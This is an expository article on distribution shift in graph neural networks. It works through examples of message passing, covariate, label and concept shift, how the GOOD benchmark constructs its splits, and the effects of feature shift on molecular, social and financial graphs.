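# Distribution shift in graph data: changes in features, size and structure in molecular, social and financial graphs

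## Graphs, graph neural networks and the assumption that test data resemble training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data people later apply it to. In graph data the examples are networks or parts of networks, such as atoms joined by bonds, people joined by friendships, or bank accounts joined by payments. A chemist may train a model on known compounds and then apply it to a new family of molecules. A payments firm may train one on last year's transfers and use it to screen this year's. Accuracy often falls on the new graphs, and how far it falls depends a good deal on whether the change is in the attributes of the nodes, the number of nodes, the connections between them, or the labels.

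### Graphs as data

A graph consists of nodes and edges that link pairs of nodes. *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the common notation for graphs. N is the number of nodes. The adjacency matrix A is an N × N table with a 1 in row u, column v if an edge links nodes u and v, and a 0 otherwise. The feature matrix X has one row of numbers describing each node. Y stands for the labels the model should predict, which may be one per node or one for the whole graph.

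Ethanol is a small example. Without its hydrogen atoms, which chemists often leave out, it is a chain of carbon, carbon and oxygen, so N = 3 and the rows of A are 010, 101 and 010. X can mark each atom's element, with (1, 0) for carbon and (0, 1) for oxygen, and Y might be one number for the molecule, such as its solubility in water. The entries of A can also hold more than a 0 or a 1. In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) filled them with the type of each bond and the distance between each pair of atoms.

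In a social network, the nodes are users, and N may be in the millions. A row of X might hold a user's language and account age, and Y might give each user's community. If friendship is mutual, A is symmetric. In a payment network, A is usually asymmetric because money moves from a payer to a payee. The entry in row u, column v of A can be the amount that account u sent to account v, and Y can record which accounts are fraudulent.

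### Message passing on four nodes

A graph neural network (GNN) computes a representation of each node, which is a list of numbers, from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. It works in rounds called layers. Gilmer and colleagues gave the procedure the name message passing and showed that at least eight earlier models were versions of it. Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction*, analyse a simple version in which one layer is

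h′(v) = φ( W₁ h(v) + W₂ Σ h(u) ), with the sum taken over all neighbours u of v.

Here h(v) is the current representation of node v, initially v's row of X, and h′(v) is the next one. Training adjusts the weight matrices W₁ and W₂. The function φ is a simple non-linear one, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

Consider a graph with four nodes, where a, b and c form a triangle and d is connected only to c. Each node has a single number as its feature, so the weight matrices are single numbers too, here W₁ = 2 and W₂ = 1. No value is negative, so ReLU changes nothing. The last two columns repeat the calculation with the mean of the neighbours instead of their sum.

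| Node | Row of A | Feature | Sum of neighbours | New value (sum) | Mean of neighbours | New value (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 1 1 0 | 1 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 2·1 + 8 = 10 | 4 | 6 |
| b | 1 0 1 0 | 3 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 2·3 + 6 = 12 | 3 | 9 |
| c | 1 1 0 1 | 5 | 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 | 2·5 + 6 = 16 | 2 | 12 |
| d | 0 0 1 0 | 2 | 5 | 2·2 + 5 = 9 | 5 | 9 |

After the first layer, the value of node a reflects b and c but not d, which is two steps away. A second layer with the same weights and sums gives a the value 2·10 + 12 + 16 = 48. If d had started at 3 instead of 2, c would have been 17 after the first layer and a would have been 49 after the second. Each layer therefore extends the neighbourhood that influences a node by one step.

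The formula gives the same result whatever order the neighbours are stored in, because it adds them up. It also uses the same weights at every node, so a trained network can run on a graph of any size or shape, as Bahi (2026) points out in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*. This is convenient, but it also means that a network trained on graphs of 20 nodes will accept a graph of 20,000 and return an answer without any warning.

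### Readout, and the choice between sum and mean

Some predictions concern the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. For these, the network needs a further step, the readout, which combines the final node representations into one representation of the graph. An ordinary neural network then turns that representation into the prediction. In the example, a sum readout after one layer gives 10 + 12 + 16 + 9 = 47, and a mean readout gives 11.75. If we treat two separate copies of the four-node graph as one eight-node graph, the sum doubles to 94 but the mean stays at 11.75.

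Sums and means also differ when a network combines the features of a node's neighbours. In *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved that a sum can distinguish any two collections of neighbours, even if they differ only in how often the same features repeat, provided the features are first transformed in a suitable way. A mean retains only the proportions, so it can't distinguish a node with one red and one green neighbour from a node with two of each.

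How much accuracy a network loses by averaging over neighbours instead of summing depends on the task. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on graphs of Reddit discussions, giving every node the same feature so that the networks could use only the graphs' structure. Their sum-based network, the graph isomorphism network (GIN), reached 92.4% accuracy on the task with two classes and 57.5% on the task with five. The averaging networks scored 50% and 20%, no better than guessing. Adding each node's number of neighbours as a feature raised one averaging network to only about 71% and 41%. But averaging loses little when features are rich and seldom repeat, as with the words of a scientific article. Xu and colleagues suggest this is one reason why averaging models such as the widely used graph convolutional network (GCN) do well at sorting articles by subject.

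None of these tests involved a distribution shift. When test graphs differ from the training graphs, the sum's sensitivity to the number of neighbours can become a weakness instead of an advantage.

### Many graphs or one

In a graph-level task each example is a whole graph with its own label. QM9, the dataset Gilmer and colleagues used, contains about 134,000 small organic molecules with 13 computed properties for each. No bond joins one molecule to another, so we can at least reasonably treat them as separate draws from a large pool of molecules.

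In a node-level task the examples are the nodes, and often they all belong to one graph. These examples are dependent even without distribution shift. In the four-node calculation, changing the feature of d changed the representation of c after one layer and that of a after two, so the predictions for a, c and d depend on overlapping inputs. The labels are often related as well, since friends in a social graph tend to resemble each other.

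Node-level training can also be transductive or inductive. Transductive training includes the unlabelled test nodes and their edges, whereas inductive training withholds them. According to Bahi, a model can do well in the transductive setting and badly in the inductive one if it has in effect memorised positions in one particular graph.

### What ordinary training guarantees

Most training uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is, and training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the training set. This average is called the empirical risk. The user cares about the true risk, which is the expected loss over all the examples the model could be given.

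The bridge between the two is the i.i.d. assumption, which holds that training and test examples are independent draws from one and the same distribution P. A classical theorem, which Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*, restate for GNNs, makes the bridge precise for tasks with two classes. Write R(f) for the error rate of model f under P, R̂(f) for its error rate on M training examples, and D for the VC dimension of the family of models. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples to which some model in the family can fit every possible assignment of the two labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model f in the family satisfies

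R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( 2D ln(eM/D) / M ) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2M ).

If D is 100, M is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, the two added terms come to about 0.35. If M rises to a million, they fall to about 0.05. The bound has to cover every model at once because training picks f after looking at the data, and a formula for a model fixed in advance would not apply to f. Covering every model makes the bound loose. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that most bounds of this type are vacuous for GNNs and imply little in practice.

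Practitioners use a simpler method. They set aside some examples at random, train on the rest and measure the error on the examples they set aside. Because the model is fixed before the test examples are used, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws, applies directly. With 1,000 independent test graphs, the measured error rate lies within about 4.3 percentage points of the true one, with probability 95%. This guarantee holds however complicated the network is, but it covers only the error on graphs drawn from P.

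Nodes in a single graph depend on one another, so guarantees that assume independent examples don't apply to them directly. Several theorists therefore treat the graph as fixed and assume that only the choice of which nodes are labelled is random. They then bound the difference between the average loss on the labelled nodes and on the rest. The bound relies on that random choice, so if the labelled nodes are, for example, the oldest accounts or those in one country, it no longer covers the other accounts.

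When training and test distributions differ, the theorem and the inequality no longer apply. A model may still do well on the test data, but ERM gives no reason to expect it, as the four-node graph shows. Suppose the training labels are only on a and b, which have two neighbours each. One candidate model adds the sum of the neighbours' features to twice the node's own feature. Another adds twice the neighbours' mean instead. With exactly two neighbours, the sum equals twice the mean, so both models give 10 at a and 12 at b, and their training losses are equal whatever the labels are. At c, which has three neighbours, the first model gives 16 and the second 14. At d, which has one, they give 9 and 14. More training data would not distinguish the models if every labelled node had two neighbours. Which one is learned then depends on something other than the training loss, such as the designer's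 choice of architecture or randomness in the training run.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

No method can correct for a distribution shift without assuming that something stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs. If the "cat" and "dog" labels swap while the pictures stay the same, the classifier is wrong wherever it used to be right, but unlabelled pictures give no sign of the change. Researchers therefore sort shifts by what they leave unchanged. The joint probability P(x, y) of an input x and a label y equals both P(x) P(y | x) and P(y) P(x | y), and each of the usual assumptions specifies a factor that stays fixed or one that changes.

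Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, the clinic might start to admit older patients, which changes the mix of X-rays but not the probability that a given X-ray indicates pneumonia. If a model had learned P(y | x) correctly for every input, its estimates would still be correct. Real models learn it only where they have training data, so the shift causes errors on unfamiliar inputs, as it did at nodes c and d.

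Under label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) does not. For example, an epidemic might raise the share of patients with pneumonia from 0.1% to 5% without changing the symptoms the disease produces. Lipton and colleagues consider the case where the only feature is a cough. Suppose 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of other patients do. The probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia is then about 0.9% before the epidemic and about 32% during it, so a model trained before the outbreak will badly underestimate the risk.

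Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). If doctors adopt a new diagnostic criterion, an X-ray they used to call healthy may now count as pneumonia, and a model trained on the old labels would learn the wrong answer for it. P(y | x) also changes under label shift, as in the cough example, but that change follows arithmetically from the new class proportions and can be corrected once they are estimated. This correction doesn't work when the meaning of the labels changes. For the extreme cases, Dive into Deep Learning suggests little beyond collecting new labels and training again.

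Zhang and colleagues extend these definitions to graphs by replacing x with the pair (A, X). A covariate shift can then be a change in the features, the number of nodes or how the nodes are connected.

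## How shifts in graph data are classified and how test splits reproduce them

A classification of shifts in graph data needs to specify which part of the data changes (the node features, the number of nodes, the connections or the labels) and whether the relation between graph and label changes too. This relation is P(Y | G), where G is the pair (A, X). It gives the probability of each label for a given graph or, in a node-level task, for a node and its surroundings. The table has one case for each combination. The scaffold of a molecule, mentioned in the third row, consists of its ring systems and the chains that link them, without the side chains.

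| What changes | The relation stays the same | The relation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Gamers on the streaming site Twitch speak a new language and play other games, but the same games and friendships still point to mature content. | A new privacy law changes what users put in their profiles, so a sparse profile no longer suggests what it used to. |
| Size | Molecules are larger or smaller than those in the training set, but the same chemistry decides whether they stop HIV from replicating. | Online discussions grow tenfold, and moderators raise the number of participants at which they call one "viral". |
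| Structure | Molecules have new scaffolds, but the same chemistry decides whether they stop HIV from replicating. | Fraudsters start to trade mostly with honest accounts, so honest trading partners no longer suggest an honest account. |
| Labels | A new library of compounds has a larger share of active ones, but each compound keeps the label it would have had before. | A bank extends its definition of fraud to payments it used to accept. |

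The test sets for the Twitch case and the two HIV cases come from *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for graph models under distribution shift. The privacy law case adapts an example from *DeCaf* (Han, Rangwala and Ning, 2024). The other four cases are hypothetical.

The bottom row depends on the others. P(Y) is the sum of P(G) P(Y | G) over all graphs, so class proportions can change only if the graphs, the relation, or both change. In the compound library example the graphs must have changed, and in the bank example the relation has.

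Zhang and colleagues use a similar grid in their survey, and divide both covariate shift and concept shift by the part that changes. But they count a change in either P(Y | G) or P(G | Y) as concept shift, and P(G | Y) can change while P(Y | G) stays the same. Suppose all the training molecules have one scaffold, all the test molecules have another, and half of each set is active. P(G | Y) is then completely different in the test set, because the active molecules have a different scaffold, but P(Y | G) may be unchanged.

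### Why size is hard to separate from structure

The adjacency matrix A has one row per node, so changing a graph's size always changes A. *Graph Structure Extrapolation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a change in size as a global structural shift and a change in scaffold as a local one.

Shifts in size and structure overlap because a graph that changes size must also change in density, average number of neighbours, or both. Density is the share of possible pairs of nodes that have an edge, and the average number of neighbours equals the density times N − 1, where N is the number of nodes. In a social network of 20 people with a density of 0.2, the average person has 3.8 friends. If the network grows to 200 people at the same density, the average rises to 39.8 friends. If people keep 3.8 friends on average, the density falls to about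 0.02.

How much a change in size affects a graph neural network depends on how the graph grows. Two separate copies of the four-node graph from the previous section have eight nodes and a lower density, but every node has the same neighbourhood as before, so message passing gives it the same representation. Adding nodes to the end of a long path also leaves most neighbourhoods unchanged. In a wheel, however, the hub connects to every node on the rim, so each new rim node gives the hub another neighbour. A model may therefore fail on larger graphs because of the number of nodes N itself, for example through a sum readout, or because the neighbourhoods changed as the graph grew. Size still has its own row in the table because counting nodes is easy and requires no labels, and a change in the count is a sign that other properties may have changed.

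### Three formal schemes

Gui and colleagues factor the joint distribution as P(G) P(Y | G) and use the usual definitions of covariate and concept shift. They also assume that some features of the graph fully determine the label, some have a non-causal association with it, and some are independent of it. In a molecule, for example, a particular chemical group might determine whether the compound is active, while the scaffold is supposed to be irrelevant.

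*Structural Re-weighting Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) factor the distribution the other way round. They deal only with node-level tasks and assume that features and edges depend on the node labels, which the 2024 paper writes as X ← Y → A. Feature shift is a change in P(X | Y), meaning that the features of nodes in a given class change. Structural shift is a change in P(A, Y). Since P(A, Y) = P(A | Y) P(Y), it can come from a change in class proportions, which is label shift, or from a change in how nodes of given classes connect, which both papers call conditional structure shift (CSS).

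The 2023 paper uses a conditional distribution for features and a joint one for structure because the features of different nodes are often independent once their labels are known, whereas edges create dependencies among nodes and their labels.

The choice between the two ways matters only when someone assumes that one factor stays fixed, and which assumption is more plausible depends on the domain. A fraudster usually decides to commit fraud before making the payments, and a paper's subject influences both its words and its citations, so it makes sense to start from the label in these cases. A molecule's activity against HIV results from its structure, so P(Y | G) is the more natural factor to hold fixed.

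Han and colleagues define shifts using a hidden vector z for each node, which stands for everything that is true of that node. For a person, z would include beliefs and personality as well as age and education. One linear map turns z into the node's features x, and another turns it into the label y. Two nodes are more likely to link if further linear maps of their hidden vectors give similar results. A summary of a node's neighbours is denoted a. Covariate shift is a change in P(z), the distribution of the hidden vectors. Concept shift is a change in the map that produces the features or in the maps that produce the edges, while P(z) stays the same. For example, a social network might change its recommendation algorithm, so that the same people form different links.

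Han and colleagues argue that P(y | a, x) changes under all of these shifts. If they are right, covariate shift in the usual sense, where the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, doesn't occur in node-level tasks, and the middle column of the table should be empty for those tasks.

Their proof doesn't quite establish this. For covariate shift, they argue that P(y, a, x) and P(a, x) both change and infer that their ratio, P(y | a, x), changes too. But a ratio can stay the same when both its parts change. If a user's profile revealed z completely, the profile would fix the label whatever the distribution of z, and P(y | a, x) couldn't change. It is safer to conclude that P(y | a, x) *can* change whenever the profile and the neighbours don't reveal everything relevant, which is probably normal in social data.

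The same gap also affects the claim that P(y | x) stays constant under covariate shift. Suppose profiles show people's jobs but not their health, and the label depends on health. If illness becomes more common in one job, P(y | x) changes for everyone in that job.

### One change under different names

The schemes give different names to a change in class proportions. Han and colleagues created such a change in the citation network Cora and several other graphs by dividing the nodes unevenly between the training and test sets. In their example with six classes, 80% of the training nodes come from the first two classes, 10% from the next two and 10% from the last two. In the test set, the shares are 10%, 10% and 80%.

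They call a change in the mix of classes covariate shift, because it changes P(z) but not the maps from z to features and edges. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, it is label shift, because P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) and P(A | Y) are meant to stay fixed. It is also structural shift in that scheme, because P(A, Y) has P(Y) as a factor and so can change even if no node has gained or lost a neighbour.

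Under the definitions in GOOD, whether a change in class proportions is concept shift or covariate shift depends on how ambiguous the nodes are. Suppose class 1 makes up 40% of the papers in a citation graph's training set and class 6 makes up 5%, and the test set reverses these proportions. If a paper's words and citations fit classes 1 and 6 equally well and fit no other class, the probability that it belongs to class 1 is 40/45, or 89%, in training and 5/45, or 11%, in the test set. P(Y | G) has changed, so this is concept shift. If words and citations always determined the class, only P(G) would change, which is covariate shift.

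A paper's name for a shift can also conflict with its own formula. *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift*, a 2025 paper on molecular and other graphs, defines covariate shift as the appearance of new environment features, such as scaffolds, in the test set. In its formula, P(G) changes while P(G | Y) stays fixed. But if P(G | Y) is fixed, P(G) can change only because P(Y) does, and a scaffold that was impossible in training for every class remains impossible in the test set. The formula therefore describes label shift, perhaps because of a notation error. To judge whether a method suits a given problem, readers should check which distribution it holds fixed rather than rely on the name of the shift.

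### How GOOD builds its splits

GOOD contains 11 datasets, six with graph-level tasks and five with node-level tasks. Eight are real, two are synthetic, and one consists of real images of digits that Gui and colleagues turned into graphs and coloured. For each dataset, Gui and colleagues chose one or two domain features, properties that should have no bearing on the label. These are the scaffold and the number of atoms for molecules, the user's language for Twitch, and the year, the number of neighbours or the variety of words in a paper for citation networks. Each of the 17 pairs of dataset and feature has a covariate split, a concept split and a random split for comparison, which makes 51 splits.

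To make a covariate split of real data, Gui and colleagues sort the examples by the domain feature, cut the list into segments and assign different segments to training, validation and testing, so that no domain appears in more than one of them. They also set aside a random part of the training segments. Accuracy on that part is in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and accuracy on the unseen segments is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. When they sorted the HIV molecules by scaffold, about 60% went into training and about 10% into each of four other sets, a validation set and a test set with familiar scaffolds and a validation set and a test set with new ones.

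Sorting by the domain feature guarantees that P(G) changes, but P(Y | G) is only assumed to stay the same, because the feature is believed to be irrelevant to the label. Gui and colleagues concede that irrelevant features may be hard to separate in practice from merely associated ones, though they expect the benchmark to work anyway.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, a theoretical paper from 2026, shows that the usual measure of change in P(Y | X) is ill-defined when training and test inputs cover different ranges. If no training molecule has a certain scaffold, the training distribution doesn't specify how likely such a molecule is to be active, so the test labels can't be compared with anything. Placing a new scaffold in the middle column of the table is therefore a judgement based on chemistry that the data alone can't confirm.

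To make a concept split, Gui and colleagues screen the dataset, selecting each example for the first group with a probability that depends on both its domain and its label. They remove the selected examples, repeat the scan with other probabilities for the next group, and put whatever is left in the last group. Suppose there are 2,000 molecules, half with scaffold S and half with scaffold T, and half of each are active. The training set takes active molecules with S and inactive molecules with T with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.1. Its expected contents are 450 active and 50 inactive molecules with S, and 50 active and 450 inactive molecules with T. The test set gets the rest, which is expected to be 50 active and 450 inactive molecules with S, and 450 active and 50 inactive molecules with T.

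| | S, active | S, inactive | T, active | T, inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All molecules | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Training set | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Test set | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 |

In the training set, 90% of the molecules with S are active, compared with 10% in the test set. A model that learned to recognise S instead of the cause of the activity would do well on the training set and very badly on the test set. Gui and colleagues first group the labels into high and low for tasks that predict a number and for tasks with many classes, such as the 70 subjects in GOOD's version of Cora.

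Benchmark designers can plant a spurious correlation directly in synthetic data. In GOOD-Motif, each graph consists of a small motif, which alone determines the label, attached to a larger base. In one concept split, the training set has three groups, or environments, in which "house" motifs are attached to wheel-shaped bases 95% to 99% of the time, and each of the other motifs is also usually paired with a particular base. The test set has no such pairing. The small differences between environments are the only evidence in the training data that the pairing is unreliable.

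### What a concept split really changes

In the example, half of the molecules in each set have scaffold S and half are active, so the distributions of scaffolds and labels are each the same in training and test. But the distribution of input graphs, P(G), differs. If a particular chemical group makes a molecule active, molecules with both that group and S make up 45% of the training set and 5% of the test set. This shift is unavoidable because tying the label to the domain also ties the features that determine the label to the domain. Gui and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they can build "major concept shifts" only "with necessary covariate shifts".

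Their assumptions also imply, though they don't say so, that P(Y | G) is the same in both sets. If the group fully determines activity, a molecule that contains it is active in either set. P(Y | scaffold) does change, but a model that relied on the group would be right in both sets. When a bank redefines fraud, by contrast, no feature in the old data would have let a model predict the new labels.

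On real data the contrast is less sharp, because measurements contain errors and a graph leaves out some of what determines the label. If a molecule with S has a 50% chance of being active given everything in its graph, screening raises that chance to 90% in the training set and lowers it to 10% in the test set. P(Y | G) then changes, but only for examples whose graphs don't fully determine their labels.

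### Mixed shifts in real data

*Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2023) objects that purely covariate or purely concept shifts rarely happen in practice. It also argues that the GOOD benchmark can implement such shifts properly only on synthetic graphs or by adding synthetic features, because real data requires finding a feature with the right relation to the label.

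Their own method doesn't distinguish between the two. They calculate one structural property for every node, sort the nodes by it, and treat one half as ID and the other as OOD. The property may be popularity (measured by PageRank, which reflects how often a random walker on the graph visits a node), closeness to one popular node, or the density of links among a node's neighbours. The method works on any graph because it needs only the graph's structure, but it doesn't control what else differs between the halves. On the datasets they examined, splitting by closeness also changed the class proportions considerably, while splitting by popularity hardly did.

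A similar mixture appears in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift*, a 2026 paper on estimating class proportions. There, "structural covariate shift" means that training and test nodes come from different regions of a graph. In its example, the graph has three clusters, each consisting mostly of one class. The training nodes come from all three clusters and the test nodes from only one, so the class proportions change. This isn't pure label shift either, because the few class B nodes in class A's cluster have different neighbours from those in class B's own cluster.

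Splits by a single feature can also mix kinds of shift. In 2023, Liu and colleagues measured CSS on Cora splits designed as in GOOD. For each pair of classes, they estimated the probability that a node in one links to a node in the other, then averaged the relative differences between training and test data. A score of 0 means no difference. The split by number of neighbours scored 1.00, equivalent to every probability differing by a factor of 2.4. The split by variety of words, which is supposed to shift features, still scored 0.56, equivalent to a factor of 1.7. Some of this may be noise, since 70 classes form 2,485 pairs, many of which probably have few links. Even so, it would be unwise to treat the word split as a test of feature shift alone.

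Natural shifts combine changes in features and neighbourhoods to different degrees. Han and colleagues compared nodes of the same class across graphs using Hotelling's T-squared, a statistic that measures how far apart two groups' averages are. In friendship networks from different American universities, neighbourhoods differed much more than features did. In Elliptic, a financial network recorded in 43 snapshots, both differed, features slightly more, and the differences grew over time. The statistic misses changes that leave the averages the same, and it concerns P(X | Y) and its counterpart for neighbourhoods, which can change without any change in P(Y | G).

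Bazhenov and colleagues are probably right about how rare pure shifts are, and they acknowledge that their own splits are also artificial and that natural ones would be preferable where they exist. But controlled splits can help explain why a model fails, which natural splits can't do. When accuracy falls between one year's payments and the next, the fall alone doesn't show whether the features, the connections or the meaning of the labels caused it. In GOOD-Motif the cause of every label is known, so a failure on new bases shows that the model relied on the base. GOOD also applies both covariate and concept splits to the same domain feature, which can reveal that a remedy works for only one of them. When the HIV data were split by size, Gui and colleagues found that one method beat ordinary training on the concept split but did worse on the covariate split.

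Such comparisons are sound when two methods are tested on the same split, but less sound across splits, because the splitting procedures produce training sets of different sizes. When the HIV data are split by molecule size, the covariate split has 26,169 training molecules and the concept split has 14,454, so a difference in accuracy between the two could partly reflect the amount of training data.

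## Feature shift: when the attributes of nodes change

Feature shift is a change in the distribution of the numbers that describe nodes or edges. It occurs, for example, when inflation raises the amounts in a payment network, a new sensor reads slightly lower than the old one, or a website starts asking its users for different details. A graph neural network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, so changes in the neighbours' features affect the node too. Whether combining features helps or hurts under feature shift depends largely on whether the nodes change together or separately.

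### An offset shared by all nodes

Suppose every feature in the four-node graph from the first section rises by 1. If the network averages over neighbours, each node's new value rises by 3, with 2 from its own feature and 1 from the average. If it sums over neighbours, a and b rise by 4, c by 5 and d by 3, because each neighbour adds another 1. A common offset therefore passes through an average unchanged but grows with the number of neighbours in a sum.

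Averaging over neighbours reduces independent noise but not an offset that all the neighbours share. If the features of ten neighbours contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the errors partly cancel, and their average has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32. The offset stays the same size, so it becomes about 3.2 times as large relative to the noise.

This example uses invented numbers. A graph has two equally common classes, and each node has one feature. The feature's mean is +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Each node has ten neighbours, eight of which share its class. One classifier uses only the node's own feature, and another uses only the average of its neighbours' features. Both predict the first class if their input is above 0.

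For a node in the first class, the neighbours' average has a mean of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Now let every feature in the graph drop by d. If the classifier's input had means of +m and −m before the drop and has noise s, the error rate is

½ Φ((d − m)/s) + ½ Φ((−d − m)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first term covers nodes in the first class and the second term the rest. For the feature-only classifier m = 1 and s = 1, and for the averaging one m = 0.6 and s = 0.32. The last column shows what would happen if all ten neighbours shared the node's class, so that m = 1 and s = 0.32.

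| Drop in every feature | Own feature only | Average, 8 of 10 neighbours share the class | Average, all 10 share the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 9% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 23% | 37% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 50% | 47% |

Without a shift, averaging cuts the error rate from 16% to 3%. After a drop of 0.8, averaging does worse than ignoring the graph. It misclassifies 74% of the nodes in the first class and almost none in the second.

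The last column shows that the reduction in noise is only part of the reason. With neighbours all of one class, averaging still does better at a drop of 0.8, because the first class's mean stays above the threshold. Neighbours from the other class lower that mean from 1 to 0.6, so a smaller drop pushes it below 0. A second round of averaging would reduce the mean to 0.36. Extra layers can therefore improve accuracy on familiar data while reducing the offset that the model can tolerate.

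When only a few nodes change, however, averaging reduces the effect. If one of a node's ten neighbours drops by 0.8, the average falls by 0.08, and the averaging classifier's error rate rises only from 2.9% to about 3.3%. But if that neighbour drops by 8, perhaps because someone typed a number into the wrong field, the average falls by 0.8 and the error rate is 37% again. The change would affect the feature-only classifier only at the altered node.

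In this example the features are as informative as before, and moving the threshold to −0.8 would restore the original error rates. The old threshold is wrong because the relation between feature and label has changed. A node with a feature of 0.2 has a 60% chance of belonging to the first class before the drop and an 88% chance after it. The relation could stay the same if the offset also moved the labels, as when a hotter summer raises both temperatures and electricity use.

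### Equal feature distributions, different representations

Comparing the overall distribution of node features in the training graph and the new graph can miss feature shift. The 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues gives an example in which both graphs have the same feature distribution and the same edges, but the distributions of their node representations differ after one layer.

A path of four nodes is enough to reproduce the effect. The two end nodes belong to class E and the two middle nodes to class M. In the training graph, the end nodes have feature 1 and the middle nodes have feature 0. In the test graph, these values are swapped. Each graph has two 1s and two 0s, so the overall distribution of features is the same. But the averages over each node's neighbours, in order along the path, are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 in the training graph and 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1 in the test graph.

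Liu and colleagues define feature shift as a change in P(X | Y), the distribution of features within each class. They prove that if two graphs have the same P(X | Y) and the same joint distribution of wiring and labels, a graph neural network's representations have the same distribution in both graphs after any number of layers. The proof goes layer by layer. Each layer computes new representations from the old ones and the wiring, so if the joint distribution of representations and wiring given the labels is the same in both graphs before a layer, it is also the same afterward.

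The result also requires features and edges to be independent once the labels are known. Suppose all four nodes on the path belong to one class. With the features 1, 1, 0, 0 the neighbour averages are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and with 1, 0, 1, 0 they are 0, 1, 0, 1. The features within the class have the same distribution in both cases, and only their arrangement differs. Something similar could happen in a social network if people of the same age began to befriend each other more, even if nobody's age or number of friends changed.

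Comparing features class by class is hard because the labels of the new graph are usually unknown. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the representations after the last layer, which reflect both the features and their arrangement.

### Unfamiliar values and misleading ones

In a feature shift, nodes can also have values that the model never saw in training, or familiar values may no longer indicate the same label. *Graph Data Augmentation with Contrastive Learning on Covariate Distribution Shift* calls the second case correlation shift.

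Unfamiliar values cause errors because the training data don't constrain how the model responds to them. Suppose one feature records whether a paper contains a certain word, and no training paper contains it. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the feature it multiplies, which is always 0 here, so training never adjusts the weight to fit a label. Unless the training procedure shrinks unused weights, the weight keeps its random starting value. When the word appears in a test paper, that value affects the representations of the paper and its neighbours.

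When feature values are misleading, the training data do constrain the model's predictions, but toward the wrong labels. In the previous section's example of a concept split, the link between scaffold and label reverses, so the accuracy of a classifier that used only the scaffold would fall from 90% to 10%, much worse than guessing. If the link disappeared instead, accuracy would fall to 50%.

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) reports such a reversal in an experiment on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. A network trained in the ordinary way (ERM) did badly once the link between colour and label reversed. Its learned representations formed two clusters, one for each colour, so it had relied almost entirely on colour rather than the digit's shape.

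In a graph, a feature of a node's neighbour can mislead the model. *SCL-GNN* (Zhang and Dai, 2026) gives the example of a network of researchers where a model must predict who works on AI. If many of the AI researchers in the training data happen to collaborate with students, the model may treat a student collaborator as evidence of AI research. It may then misclassify AI researchers in industry, where there are few students.

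Zhang and Dai also added artificial spurious features to the citation networks Cora and Pubmed, and changed them in two test sets. On Cora, SRGNN's accuracy fell from 91.57% in distribution to 80.30% and 76.31% on the shifted sets, while that of their own method fell from 97.14% to 95.62% and 95.03%. All five methods they compared were designed to withstand distribution shift, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy ordinary training would have lost. The 97% is well above the accuracy that graph networks usually reach on Cora, which suggests that the added features made the task easier.

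### Coloured digits

The GOOD benchmark tests both kinds of feature change with the GOOD-CMNIST dataset. Gui and colleagues turned 70,000 images of handwritten digits into graphs whose nodes are small patches of the image, and gave each digit a colour through its node features. The colour is the same across the whole digit, so, like the offset in the first example, it is not removed by averaging over neighbours or over the whole graph.

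In the covariate split, the training digits have five colours, and the test digits have one colour that appears in neither the training nor the validation set. In the concept split there are ten colours, each strongly associated with one digit in the training set but unrelated to the digits in the test set. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training in 2022 and in a repetition of the covariate test in *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (Niv and Rabin, 2025).

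| Split | Year | Network | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 2022 | GIN with a virtual node | 77.96% | 28.60% |
| Concept | 2022 | GIN with a virtual node | 90.00% | 42.87% |
| Covariate | 2025 | GIN with a virtual node | 78.84% | 28.74% |
| Covariate | 2025 | Attention only | 46.38% | 23.43% |
| Covariate | 2025 | GPS (message passing and attention) | 89.32% | 87.03% |

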